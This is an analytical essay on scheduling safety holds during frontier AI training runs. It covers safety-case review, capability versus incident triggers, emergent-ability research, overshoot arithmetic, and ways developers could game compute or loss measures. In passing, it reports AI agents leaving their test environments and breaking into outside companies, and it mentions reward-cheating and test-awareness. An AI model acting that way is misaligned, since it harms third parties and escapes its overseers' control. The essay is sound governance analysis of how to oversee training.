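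On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for the training process itself, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument of the kind METR's template also calls for. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor. At the time, it was still writing a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

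The documentation covers how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the detail. Developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and use checkpoints from the run to attack its containment. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run may not go ahead. These levels work like alert thresholds, but they concern how far the developer can trust its tests, not how much harm the model could do.

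*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety documentation for a training run. Another member of staff first writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to reply. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of training is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

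The guidelines also describe how runs can be paused after approval. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the developer has to start a plan for pausing every run that relies on that safety case. OpenAI was introducing these measures when it published them and expected to revise them.

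The September procedure meets the definition of a hold point better than anything OpenAI had in August because it names reviewers who can each refuse approval. However, all of them work for the company, and a run needs their approval to start or continue, not when it reaches a compute total. The hold is therefore closer to the one before fuel loading at Darlington than to a doubling schedule. The guidelines cover only RL, so a developer could complete pretraining without this review.

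OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, added a safety review before a model moves between any of three stages: research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. The company examines the model and its safeguards together, because it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research and more on alignment once a model has wider access.

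Training happens in the research stage, so these reviews control what OpenAI does with a model after training and do not interrupt the run. Outside reviewers have no veto either. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and the board's committee may oversee them, so the company chooses which decisions are reviewed further. The stage reviews therefore complement the safety case for RL but cannot replace it.

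### Capability triggers and incident triggers

A capability trigger is a measurement of what a model can do, while an incident trigger is something that has gone wrong, such as an agent leaving its permitted environment. The Astra hold on 7 August had a capability trigger and the September pause had an incident trigger, although both involved hacking.

Whether a model causes an incident depends on the security around it as well as on its ability. A modest model can cause one in a badly configured test, while a very capable model in a well-isolated environment may never cause any. Meta, for example, blamed a misconfiguration when one of its models broke into another company during a test. Both a pause after an incident and a long period without incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

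The two triggers also require different evidence before work resumes. After 20 September, OpenAI had to close a gap in its containment and look for others. The Astra finding required it to raise its protections to match a level of ability, which meant moving workloads even though nothing had gone wrong in them.

An incident trigger works only after someone notices the incident and works out who caused it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. A developer could do a lot of training in those four months. OpenAI's monitoring rule shortens the delay to about an hour if it works as intended, but only for behaviour the monitors detect.

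An incident trigger can still catch a danger that nobody thought to test for. Before July, a reviewer would have learned little from scores on hacking tasks about whether OpenAI's test environment could contain the models. The incident exposed that weakness, but it also harmed Hugging Face.

### Why no pause followed a compute schedule

None of these pauses is known to have been triggered by reaching a set amount of compute. That was almost certain beforehand, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all moved away from the compute intervals in their early policies. Because no company was using such a schedule, the lack of these pauses is not evidence of how well one would have worked.

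Compute may also have played a part that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI did not explain how it timed the evaluations that caused alarm about Astra. It could have scheduled them by date, stage of training or amount of compute. A test scheduled by compute can lead to a capability-triggered hold, as the early company policies intended.

The list of pauses is probably also incomplete. OpenAI disclosed its two-week RL pause only after the fact, and Anthropic's pretraining delay first appeared in the risk factors of a prospectus. A company that stopped for three days to test a checkpoint and found nothing would have little reason to announce it. Incidents are much harder to keep quiet, particularly when the victim is another company, so public records will tend to contain more incident-triggered pauses than routine ones.

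No regulator ordered any of the pauses or decided when they would end. The companies chose when to stop, so the dates reflect their own judgement of the danger, the state of their engineering and how far they were willing to fall behind competitors. The pauses are therefore better evidence of why a company stops voluntarily than of when it should stop. Amodei himself argues against relying entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

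The pauses suggest that a hold can last longer than a reviewer needs to read test results. OpenAI's shortest dated pause lasted 11 days, and the company spent much of that time finding and repairing faults. The earlier calculation that a doubling schedule would add three weeks allowed a week for each review and no time for repairs. If a review had found a fault like September's, the delay would have been longer.

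Hold points also create a risk, because a checkpoint goes into testing when training stops, and models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations during tests. Before anyone tests an unfinished model for hacking ability, the reviewer needs evidence that the test environment can contain it.

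## Which schedule catches a fast capability gain

A sudden capability gain just after a stop can go unnoticed for weeks, whereas reviewers have several chances to catch a gradual one. The risk depends on how abruptly abilities appear, which researchers have debated since 2022, and on how far training continues before the next stop or test.

### The debate about emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³.

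Experts have also misjudged why a model lacked an ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with about 3 × 10²³ training operations. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google later trained its PaLM models with a similar design, and more training was enough to raise their scores well above chance, between 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

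These results show little about how fast an ability appears during a run, because each point on the charts is a separate finished model. The two PaLM models differ tenfold in compute, so a developer that held at each doubling would have stopped three times between them. The improvement could have come within one doubling or gradually over the whole range.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task 3% of the time. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 90% it completes 35%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the completion rate seems to jump. Quanta Magazine reports that with a different scoring rule, the researchers found that larger models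 got steadily more digits right in addition problems, with no sudden change.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer rose with size even while their scores were still near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where a model picks one answer and has no intermediate steps that scoring could hide. The sudden gains that Du and colleagues linked to loss also remained under a continuous score. Other scientists quoted by Quanta Magazine also think the scoring explanation doesn't settle the matter.

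For hold points, an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. A ten-step attack on a computer network succeeds only if every step does, so the danger can grow suddenly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. The scoring argument is still useful for choosing what to measure as a warning. In the ten-step example, a hold triggered when the model gets 75% of individual steps right would take effect while it still completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks.

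### Checkpoints from a single run

Researchers can measure the speed of a gain more directly by testing checkpoints saved during the same run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* with Pythia, a set of small open models whose developers published many checkpoints. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. For each size, they used ten runs with different random starting weights.

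The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of the run, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart out of 143,000, so a skill could go from absent to present in less than 1% of training. Models of the same size acquired the same skill at different times, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models acquired skills in fewer training steps on average, though each step of a larger model takes more compute. The researchers traced the jumps to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Copying the patterns from just after a jump into the checkpoint before it reproduced most of the new skill.

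These models are tiny, and each task consisted of a single example. Hacking draws on many skills, and if each appears at a different random moment, the overall ability may grow quite smoothly. Still, the runs varied enough that the date on which one acquired a particular skill may not reliably predict when a new run will.

Some jumps are predictable. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue it the same way. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when they appear, based on the length of the training texts and the number processed at each step, and it fitted equally well for three different random starts. The researchers could fit the formula because they trained models with many different settings and saw the same mechanism appear each time. A frontier developer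 cannot do that for a new ability. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model, notes that most projects can afford only one full-length run.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested nine checkpoints from the pretraining of another 30-billion-parameter model. They gave each checkpoint the first few steps of a software repair and let it continue on its own, without first training it to follow instructions. The 500 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The table shows how often the model fixed the bug in a single attempt.

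| Checkpoint | What was new in that stage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | Higher-quality text, smaller adjustments to the weights | 10.15% |
| Two-thirds through stage 3 | Records of AI agents at work, texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 22.95% |
| End of stage 3 | The same | 27.30% |
| End of stage 4 | Texts of up to 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| End of stage 5 | Texts of up to 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

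The success rate more than doubled within the first two-thirds of stage 3. The jump followed a change in both the training data and the text length, so the researchers could not separate their effects. A schedule based on compute would place a hold just after such a change only by chance. But developers plan these changes in advance, so a reviewer could require a hold shortly after each one.

The choice of test also matters. Between the two-thirds point and the end of stages 1, 3 and 4, the repair score rose by 2.23, 4.35 and 1.10 percentage points, while the average of the team's ordinary benchmarks changed by 0.25, 0.09 and −0.13 points. A developer using that average to trigger a hold would have seen almost no change. In stage 2 the pattern was reversed, with the ordinary benchmarks rising by 2.31 points and the repair score by 0.73.

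*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that an open model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, improved steadily across checkpoints in the middle phase of training. But MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, so a sudden gain in one subject would barely change the overall score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect, in which opposite trends on tasks of different difficulty make overall performance look stagnant. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that no specific ability has improved suddenly.

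### A hacking trend that failed to predict the next models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

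A developer that tested every six months and trusted the first estimate would expect the horizon to grow 1.7-fold between tests. Under the second estimate, it would grow 2.4-fold, and the two new models exceeded even that. The second estimate failed to predict these models even though it had looked fairly solid, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. This suggests that a developer should not base a hold-point schedule on a forecast alone.

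AISI cannot say how far the models exceeded the trend. The longest task in its suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with older models. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models are outliers or the start of a faster trend. Its chart compares different models over calendar time, so it doesn't show how abruptly either model improved during training.

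After reporting on one checkpoint of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer one. The newer checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A reviewer who approved the earlier checkpoint would have approved a weaker model than the one that existed soon afterwards. AISI does not report how much training separated the two.

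### Average overshoot with fixed holds

The evidence gives no reliable way to predict when in a run a dangerous ability will appear, so any calculation has to use a range of possible points. In the earlier example run, the last approved model took 10²⁶ operations and the new one takes 1.6 × 10²⁷, which is four doublings. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once during those doublings and is equally likely to appear at any point on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to appear between 1 and 2 × 10²⁶ operations as between 8 and 16 × 10²⁶. Suppose also that the reviewer always finds the ability at the next hold.

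If the gap between two holds is g doublings long, an ability that appears in the gap has on average g/2 doublings to go before the hold. Longer gaps also contain more of the possible starting points. Taking both into account,

Average overshoot = (g₁² + g₂² + … ) ÷ (2 × G)

where G is the total number of doublings. With holds at each quarter of the planned compute, the gaps are 2, 1, 0.58 and 0.42 doublings. Their squares add up to 5.51, and dividing by 8 gives 0.69.

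| Schedule | Number of holds | Average overshoot in doublings | As a multiple of compute | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 4 | 0.5 | 1.41× | 2× |
| Every quarter of the plan | 4 | 0.69 | 1.61× | 4× |
| Every fourfold increase | 2 | 1 | 2× | 4× |
| Every sixfold increase | 2 | 1.09 | 2.1× | 6× |

With the same number of holds, the doubling schedule stops the run sooner after the ability appears, on average, than the quarter schedule. The next hold differs between the schedules in only two stretches of the run. If the ability appears between 1 and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the doubling schedule catches it one doubling earlier. If it appears between 8 and 12 × 10²⁶, the quarter schedule catches it 0.42 doublings earlier, because it has a hold at 12 × 10²⁶.

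The ranking depends on measuring overshoot as a ratio, which is the better measure of how much stronger the model becomes before anyone checks it. If the concern is how long a dangerous model runs without extra security, the doubling and quarter schedules are about equal, with average overshoots of about 13 and 12.5 days, compared with 29 for the fourfold rule.

### Adding a cheap, frequent test

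Suppose the developer also runs a short automated test every tenth of a doubling and holds training whenever the result is positive. The example run would then include 40 tests, about 11 hours apart at first and nearly a week apart by the end, so the test has to be much quicker than a full evaluation of biological or hacking skills.

Suppose the test is also poor, and fails to detect the ability half the time. If s is the spacing between tests in doublings and m is the share of tests that miss,

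Average overshoot = s × (½ + m ÷ (1 − m))

The first term is the average wait until the next test, and the second is the extra delay from misses. With s = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the total delay is 0.15 doublings, so detection comes at 1.11 times the compute at which the ability appeared. This overshoot is less than a third of the overshoot under the doubling schedule. The test could miss the ability 82% of the time and still match the doubling schedule, as long as misses are independent.

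The formula also shows how much fixed holds depend on good reviews. If a reviewer at each doubling missed the ability half the time, the average overshoot in a long run would be 1.5 doublings instead of 0.5, and the model would train to 2.8 times the compute at which the ability appeared. A miss by the reviewer adds ten times as much training as a miss by the frequent test, because the next review comes ten times later.

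Frequent testing has its own cost, which is false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of a positive result when the ability is absent, the chance of at least one needless hold during the run is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

The capability-triggered schedule causes an average of 0.4 needless holds per run. If each takes a week to clear, they delay a run by a little under three days on average, compared with three weeks for the reviews that interrupt training under the doubling schedule. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises the average to two needless holds, and at 7.5% the two schedules cause the same delay.

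The developer could reduce false alarms by immediately repeating each positive test and holding training only if the second result is also positive. The chance of a needless hold would fall from 33% to 0.4%. But the pair of tests would detect a real ability only a quarter of the time, which raises the average overshoot to 0.35 doublings. That is still better than the doubling schedule, but the developer would give up more than half of the advantage to avoid a small delay. A better solution would be to pause briefly for better tests after a first positive result, and do the long review only if those tests confirm it.

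### Periodic and event-based sampling

Control engineers have studied a similar choice, between correcting a machine at fixed times and correcting it only when a measurement shows that it has drifted too far. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two for a randomly drifting quantity that the controller tries to keep near zero. It measures performance by the variance, the average squared distance from zero, so lower is better.

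The event-based controller does nothing until the quantity is a distance d from zero, and then pushes it straight back. For this kind of random drift, the average time between corrections is d². The periodic controller makes a correction every h units of time. To compare them fairly, Åström and Bernhardsson set h equal to d², so that both make the same number of corrections on average:

Periodic variance = (3 + √3) ÷ 6 × h

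Event-based variance = h ÷ 6

The periodic variance is 3 + √3, or about 4.7, times as large as the event-based variance, so the periodic controller has to act 4.7 times as often to do equally well. This is partly because the event-based controller resets the quantity instantly, while the periodic one applies a steady push. When the periodic controller also uses instant resets, its variance is h/2, still three times as large. The event-based controller's advantage is greater for unstable systems, in which a deviation tends to grow by itself, particularly when the intervals between corrections are long. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) later found that event-based control also does better for a class of second-order systems, which have more complicated dynamics.

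Real instruments take readings at intervals, so Åström and Bernhardsson also considered a controller that measures frequently but acts only if the quantity is past the limit. With hₐ as the time between measurements, they give its variance as

d² × (1/6 + 5/6 × hₐ ÷ (hₐ + d²))

If the controller takes ten measurements in the time d², the variance is about 1.5 times that of the ideal event-based controller, but still less than half that of periodic resets every d². A developer that runs frequent, lightweight tests and holds training only after a positive result uses the same arrangement.

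The 4.7 does not carry over to AI training. The controller in the paper measures the drifting quantity exactly, whereas a capability test can miss. The paper's drift also has no sudden jumps, and each correction undoes it, while a hold does not reduce the model's capability. The calculation does support the narrower claim that a reviewer with time for only a few interventions can place them better by measuring first. How much this helps in training depends on the quality of the measurement.

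### Misses with a common cause

The estimate of 0.15 doublings assumes that test results are independent. That is reasonable if the model fails a test by bad luck, since it may pass the next one. But the assumption is wrong if the test measures the wrong skill or the evaluators always leave out a tool the model needs, because every later test will miss the capability for the same reason.

Suppose the test always detects half of all dangerous abilities and never detects the other half. Its average miss rate is still 50%. For the abilities it detects, the average overshoot is 0.05 doublings. For the others, the frequent tests have no effect, and training continues until the next fixed hold. The table compares this case with one where misses are independent, assuming a thorough review at every fixed hold and at the end of the run.

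| Schedule | Average overshoot, independent misses | Average overshoot, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent tests, review only at the end | 0.15 doublings | 1.03 doublings |
| Frequent tests and a hold at every doubling | 0.13 doublings | 0.28 doublings |

Fixed holds reduce the average overshoot by nearly three-quarters when misses have a common cause, but barely reduce it when misses are independent. More frequent tests would not achieve the same reduction. Even a test every minute would leave the second row at about 0.25 doublings, because an ability that the test can't detect goes unnoticed until the hold.

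Common causes of error are easy to find in practice. Qin and colleagues tested the same unfinished models on 100 software repairs, changing only the format in which the models wrote their actions. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 4.33% of the tasks in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% in a looser mixture of two other formats. An evaluator who chose JSON would have underestimated the model at every checkpoint, however many times they repeated the test.

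Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if they were independent. The base version of MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi, solved 37.7% of the tasks in a single attempt. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have solved 98% of them within eight attempts, but it solved 59.4%. A model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again, so repeated tests on the same few tasks will tend to produce the same errors.

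Another common cause of missed gains is testing unfinished models. *No Second Run* reports that while its 30-billion-parameter model was training, scores on the raw checkpoints appeared to stagnate, but scores after a small amount of fine-tuning kept rising. The team therefore judged progress by what each checkpoint could do after fine-tuning. A developer whose frequent test used only raw checkpoints could pass several holds without noticing a real gain.

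A fixed hold corrects these mistakes only if the reviewer uses a different method from the frequent test. The reviewer could fine-tune the checkpoint, give it better tools, or ask specialists to look for abilities that the automated test doesn't cover. If the reviewer only reads the results of the same 40 tests, the reviewer will miss the dangerous ability and the overshoot will continue after the hold.

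### Gains that need little extra compute

These calculations all measure training in doublings of compute. They fail when a model improves a lot with little additional compute, because both the fixed holds and the frequent tests then come too late.

In the example run, RL uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations, too few to reach another doubling hold. They raise total training compute by only 0.32 doublings, so a test every tenth of a doubling would run three times during the RL stage. If the developer counts RL compute separately, the same stage covers 5.3 doublings and includes 53 tests.

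Developers also use short late stages of pretraining to build particular abilities. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026), an open model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 4.2 trillion tokens of general text, then on 0.6 trillion tokens of denser material, including worked reasoning and records of agents using tools. The second stage added 14% more text, or a fifth of a doubling, so tests at every tenth of a doubling would have run only once or twice during it.

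The stages after pretraining can bring large capability gains. Qin and colleagues found that the success rate on software repairs rose from 37.7% for the base version of MiMo-V2.5 to 74% for the finished model. The comparison is only approximate because the two versions were tested with different setups.

Better data and methods can have the same effect between runs. *No Second Run* describes two pilot runs and a main run. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The second pilot needed 3 trillion tokens to reach 56.48, so the last set of changes raised the score slightly more than tripling the training text did. A schedule that counts tokens or operations would treat all three runs alike. A capability test would give a higher score at the same point in the main run, so a hold triggered by that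 test would come sooner.

A purely algorithmic gain may come without warning. *ZGCM-1* attributes a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency to a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and a further 1.1-fold gain to a change in the model's layers. Together these nearly double efficiency, which a count of raw operations leaves out. In OpenAI's November essay, Pachocki points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, which is one reason he thinks AI systems could suddenly find several at once.

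If the developer in the example had methods three times as efficient but still counted raw operations, its first doubling hold would come on day 12.5, when the model would be equivalent to one trained on six times the approved compute, not twice. The frequent tests would have to start at the beginning of the run, because by the time it passed 10²⁶ raw operations, on day 6, the model would already be at three times the approved level.

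Developers can guard against capability gains that take little compute by scheduling tests by time as well as compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, recommends that developers base testing frequency on both a fixed period and the change in effective compute, partly to allow for unexpected abilities. The review gave no credit for evaluation frequency to a company that promised only to test "on an ongoing basis".

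The interval between holds has to be short to be useful during RL. At the speed of the example run, the 4 × 10²⁶ operations of RL would take 25 days. If the developer held training at the end of pretraining and then at least every 30 days, it would finish RL without another hold. A ten-day limit would give two holds during RL, and a quick daily test would give the developer about 25 chances to catch a sudden gain between holds.

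## Which schedule a developer can manipulate

The overshoot figures in the previous section assume that the developer counts its operations accurately and makes a real effort in its tests. But every measure depends on choices the developer makes, such as where a run ends or which text to use to measure loss, and more than one choice is usually defensible. A developer that always picks the one that delays the hold could postpone many holds, and miss some entirely, without falsifying anything or breaking a rule.

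### What a late hold is worth

In the example run, the doubling schedule adds three weeks of reviews to 100 days of training, so a developer that avoided them would finish about a sixth sooner. A developer loses more from longer delays. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

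ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies would lose less from a slowdown than they fear. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods, so delaying American releases would slow them too. ChinaTalk expects limits on training inputs, which are closer to a hold point, to cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. That doesn't help OpenAI if its closest rival is Anthropic, which could catch up during any hold that applied only to OpenAI. Developers therefore have the least incentive to avoid a hold when the same schedule binds all the leading companies.

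A developer's incentive to manipulate the schedule also depends on the kind of hold. Every large enough run reaches a fixed-interval hold, so stopping there implies nothing about the model, and a company confident in its model loses only time. A capability-triggered hold suggests that the model may be dangerous and can lead to a refusal of permission to continue or to months of security work, so the developer has more to gain by avoiding it.

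### Planned compute

When a schedule divides the planned compute into equal parts, the developer controls when the holds occur by declaring how much compute it plans to use. Suppose the developer in the example declared 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations and then stopped at 1.6 × 10²⁷. The 25% hold would come on day 50 instead of day 25, at eight times the compute of the last approved model, and the run would end at the 50% hold. The reviewer would examine the model once during training instead of three times. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because a company can have good reasons to end a run early.

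*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. The regulator could then compare the plan with the number of chips the developer has reserved and for how long. This requires only paperwork and access to contracts, so a regulator could start now. The doubling schedule doesn't need this check.

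### Where one run ends and the next begins

A doubling schedule depends on what counts as the same run. If the count restarted with every run, a developer could train for 10²⁶ operations, the amount a reviewer has already approved, declare the run finished and start a new one from the resulting weights. Sixteen such runs would total 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations without a hold.

Companies already blur this boundary for ordinary reasons. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining, and that Opus 5.0 may be an early checkpoint of the run that produced Opus 5.5.

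The remedy is to carry the compute count over with the weights from one run to the next. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's weights, unless a clear criterion excludes it. The second of the sixteen runs would then start at 10²⁶ operations and reach a hold at 2 × 10²⁶. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is harder to handle. The compute that trained the first model never updates the second model's weights, so the second model's count can start near zero even if it learns a great deal from the first. The study offers guidelines for distillation and for merging models.

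Saved checkpoints let a reviewer trace a model's ancestry. Each time the developer saves one, it can send the reviewer a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it. The reviewer learns nothing about the weights, but can later confirm that a checkpoint is the one the developer saved. The hash doesn't prove that the file came from the declared run. Hashing is routine and storage is affordable. A model with 2 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes, so a copy a day for 100 days would take up 400 terabytes.

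The developer also decides which jobs belong to the run and which are separate experiments. Tech Trenches criticises a similar feature of Anthropic's 14-day rule, under which Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and exempt safety research. Amodei's essay does not mention anyone logging which jobs used the new model.

### Checking the operation count

A reviewer can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware estimate is

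Operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For the example run, a developer would need about 463,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days. The estimate from the model, for pretraining, is

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With 2 trillion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 133 trillion tokens of text, this also gives 1.6 × 10²⁷. If a developer claimed 30% utilisation, the first estimate would fall by a quarter, but the second would change only if the developer also misreported the model's size or the amount of text. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two estimates and protection for whistleblowers among the ways to verify a declared count.

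Outsiders without access can be far off when they estimate training compute. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he revised these to 450 billion and 60, which gives 7 × 10²⁵. Both sets of assumptions had seemed plausible, but the results differ fourfold.

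*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", which relies on records instead. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks it, and the operator shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. Suppose a data centre can perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. To rule out a hidden run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the verifier has to account for 87.5% of the chip time. If training methods became six times as efficient, a hidden run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations would produce an equally strong model, and the verifier would have to account for 98%.

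To check the register, the verifier could repeat parts of a declared run, training from one saved checkpoint on the same data to see whether this produces the next. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 stretches and falsified 20 of them, repeating 100 at random would catch at least one about 88% of the time and take a tenth as much compute as the full run.

Hardware that verifies what chips compute could help, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about its feasibility. The most optimistic estimate is that developing it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it can't be built in a form that rival states would trust.

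| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has | Usable now, with access to the site |
| Repeating part of a run | Whether the register is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets |
| Meters for power use and communication between chips | Patterns typical of a large training run | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but they can't show what the chips computed |
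| Limits on communication between groups of chips | That a group can't efficiently join a large run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's work matches what the operator declared | Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years |

Scher and Thiergart have in mind governments with large resources for cheating. A national regulator dealing with a domestic company has easier options, such as interviewing staff.

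### Raw and effective compute

Heim and Koessler are among many who consider compute the hardest measure to falsify. UN Scientific Advisory Board members give physical reasons for this. Large runs need many chips in a few large data centres, inspectors can count chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. These arguments are strong for the total work a data centre's chips could have done but weaker for a single run, because the same chips also do experiments, generate data and serve customers, and the developer decides how to label each job.

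These arguments do not apply to effective compute, because no inspector can count the efficiency multiplier A. The developer chooses the older method used for comparison, the size of the experiments and the performance measure. The table shows what happens in the example run under the doubling schedule if the true multiplier is 3 and the developer declares a lower one.

| Declared multiplier | Number of holds | First hold | Real effective compute at first hold, relative to approved model |
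|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Day 4 | 2× |
| 2 | 5 | Day 6 | 3× |
| 1.5 | 5 | Day 8 | 4× |
| 1 | 4 | Day 12.5 | 6× |

Later holds still come one doubling apart, so the understatement causes most of its harm at the start. An honest developer could easily get 2 instead of 3 by extrapolating from small experiments.

A reviewer with access to checkpoints could test the multiplier during the run. If the approved model had a loss of 0.80, the reviewer would note when the new run reached 0.80 on the same text. If the true multiplier were 3, this would happen after about 3.3 × 10²⁵ raw operations, on day 2. The check is technically simple, but unfinished checkpoints have a somewhat higher loss, so the multiplier would look too small unless the reviewer corrected for this. Because the check makes effective compute depend on a loss measurement, a developer that could distort the loss could also distort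 the multiplier.

### Loss

To delay a hold at a loss milestone, a developer has to make its loss look higher than it is. Companies normally want to report a low loss, so the usual safeguards are designed to catch losses that look too low. If test text leaks into the training data, for example, the model predicts that text too well, which lowers the measured loss and triggers the hold early.

O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects to loss limits partly because loss varies with the tokeniser. A developer could switch to a tokeniser that divides the test text into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the text as well as before would then have a loss per token about 5% higher, so the example run would finish at 0.71 instead of 0.67 and never reach the milestone at 0.70. Reporting bits per byte would prevent this, and a schedule could require it immediately.

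The data mix is harder to control. If the test text is computer code, as OpenAI's is, a developer could keep most code out of the training data until after the hold. The model's loss on code would stay high while it improved at everything else. On the invented curve, inflating the measured loss by just 0.02 would delay the hold at 0.70 from day 47 to day 80. A developer might order its data this way for good technical reasons, so the reviewer would need the data plan as well as the loss. A test set with many kinds of text would also help, especially if an independent body kept it secret and regularly replaced parts of it.

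No neutral body runs such a test set yet. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's test set shows that sharing one is practical, but Microsoft reported its own result. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects developers to find transferable measures once they commit to transparency. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks it is fine if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company. Such comparisons could show a trend, but the company could still distort that trend by changing the data.

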